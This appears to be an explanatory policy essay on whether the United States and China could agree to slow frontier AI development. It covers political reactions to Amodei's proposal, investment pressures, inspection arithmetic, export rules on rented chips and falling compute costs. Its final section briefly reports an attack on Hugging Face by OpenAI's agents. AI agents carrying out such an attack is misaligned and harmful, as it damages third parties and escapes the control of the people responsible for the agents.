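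When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told them to go ahead and to stop pretending they needed permission. He also suggested that they were worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. Sacks is right that a company can delay its own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, but it can't make its rivals do the same, which is the problem the letter describes.

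One government might be enough if Chinese progress depends on American models, because American labs could then slow the whole field by slowing themselves. mtslive's *America First* raises this idea but admits that it is speculation. Chinese labs trail by about seven months, and once they had closed that gap they would have to rely on their own discoveries. American labs already use several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered, so a slowdown by the United States alone would probably work only for a limited time.

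### The money behind continuing

By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Bloomberg. Most of it is for data centres and what they need, though some is unrelated. The companies have promised much of this money to builders, chipmakers and power suppliers, who would also lose from a slowdown.

Ordinary investors could also lose money if AI development slowed. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is tied to the same shares. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), share prices slipped on the first trading morning after Amodei's September essay because slower building would mean less demand for chips and construction materials. Some political pressure favours a slowdown, however, because many American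 voters oppose new data centres or fear losing their jobs to AI.

The effect of all this money on a deal depends partly on inspections. Suppose a party would gain G by cheating successfully and lose L if inspectors caught it. If q is the chance that they catch it, the party does better by keeping the agreement when

q × L > (1 − q) × G

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90%. High computing costs make cheats easier to catch, because large sites are easier to find. But the gain from cheating is also very large when an AI system is worth trillions of dollars or might give a country a decisive military advantage. If the cost of building the system then falls, cheats become harder to catch, while the gain stays as large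 as before.

Companies lose less from an agreement if they can keep selling today's models. A limit on new models might help the leading companies by making it harder for newcomers to catch up. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" for this reason. Nvidia has less to gain from a limit because it sells the chips that AI companies need to expand. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses the risks of AI as overblown. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes Trump phoning Huang during a conference on 14 September and calling the warnings "a hoax".

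### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he later wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States.

China's government objected to the essay for a different reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. It also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan,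 2026). The policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The state-backed *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. These critics were responding to one American's terms, so their objections don't show how China would respond to a limit that bound both countries equally.

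The United States and China have reached some narrow agreements. At a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his reason for sharing little with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

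After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency said Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (reported in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account mentions a limit on training or research. Bessent also said American labs had to keep their lead and that the agreement would not affect the competition.

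### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has tried for years to limit China's access to AI chips, which gives some evidence of how such limits affect development and diplomacy. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but until recently they could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this seemed legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

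A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricts this renting. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power at a data centre abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 750 H100s would reach that threshold. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule can apply to chips that a data centre has already installed.

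Suppliers also need a licence when someone else uses the rented chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). They have to ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese-owned, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The records from these checks are much the same as those inspectors would want under an international agreement.

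The threshold works better for a contest over frontier models than for a ban on superintelligence. At a quarter of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take 17 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a company below the threshold could not train a model with that much compute in a useful time. But the same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows, in about nine weeks.

The reported effects are large for companies that depend on rented computing power. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters (via The Business Times) that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, has looked for computing power in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.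 These forecasts come from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect. The full effect is still to come, because existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Other Chinese companies are less exposed. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to Chinese chips could leave China less vulnerable later. While its planned model of roughly 3 trillion parameters was running late, Z.ai released one with 750 billion and said a new design let it match models three to four times as large. If many companies respond this way, chip limits will delay Chinese developers but also push them to find methods that need fewer chips.

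### Whether a lead in chips helps a deal

The Indian Express reports that Amodei hopes a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give the United States and China more room to negotiate. The United States could slow down without falling behind, and China would have more reason to accept limits. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later seek a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

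The American lead is large enough to leave room for domestic safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training. At 2%, a tenfold advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold, a loss of around four days at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Selling China advanced chips freely would cut the advantage much further, to about twofold.

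America's computing advantage may already be less than tenfold. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that five American companies owned about five times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 as all of China, though the figure for China is very uncertain. Stronger measures would also set American labs back much more than the laws Astral Codex Ten considered. If only American labs had to wait 90 days before using a new model in research, one such delay could use up more than a third of a seven-month lead.

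Under Amodei's timetable, a deal with China alone might also no longer be enough by the time the United States felt secure enough to negotiate. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, the compute needed to match today's best models will fall by a factor of about 200 in three years and nearly 8,000 in five.

Trump, who puts the American lead at a year or more, treats it as a reason not to cooperate. Beijing's response to Amodei suggests that the lead also makes China suspicious of any limit that might keep it in second place.

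The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections or a limit on training. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that it is very important for China to stop the spiral of new controls. The offer would work only if Chinese leaders believed the relief would last, and American policy has been changeable. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to get permission to sell some chips to China. Ten months later, BIS tightened the rules on renting.

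So far the dispute over chips has not prevented narrow talks. In July, analysts warned that American sanctions on Chinese AI companies could wreck both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit, as The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reported. The leaders have since met twice, the second time in the same week as the new rule. But they have agreed only to things that don't require either side to give up much. A limit on frontier training would require far more trust, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest controls.

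### If AI becomes cheap

If AI took less computing power to develop, an effective agreement could become impossible, because more parties would have to join and each would be harder to watch. Even the United States and China would trust each other less if either could hide a serious project in an ordinary building.

Falling costs could also make governments want an agreement sooner. While AI is expensive, a leading country can hope to keep its advantage. Once criminals and small states can afford the same abilities, the leading countries gain less from racing each other and face a common threat. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the 1960s, but both supported a treaty to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

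There are some early signs of this shared interest. Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. At China's main AI forum in July, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged developers to test models before publishing them and to hold back those above a certain level of risk. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks China might eventually restrict the publication of frontier models, though the bar for doing so is high. Published models are also useful for defense. Hugging Face used one from Z.ai to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American closed models got in the way.

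If the two leading countries shared a fear of other people's AI, they would most naturally limit publishing models or selling chips to outsiders. Neither limit would stop the two countries from building superintelligence themselves. To stop, they would have to fear their own systems as well, and a fall in the price of AI gives them no particular reason to.

An agreement on such a limit is easiest to enforce while frontier AI needs large sites and two governments control nearly all the developers, but that is also when the leading government sees the most to gain from continuing. A serious accident could change its mind before costs fall much further. The attack on Hugging Face did no great damage, but it helped persuade the heads of several rival companies to ask for a slowdown.
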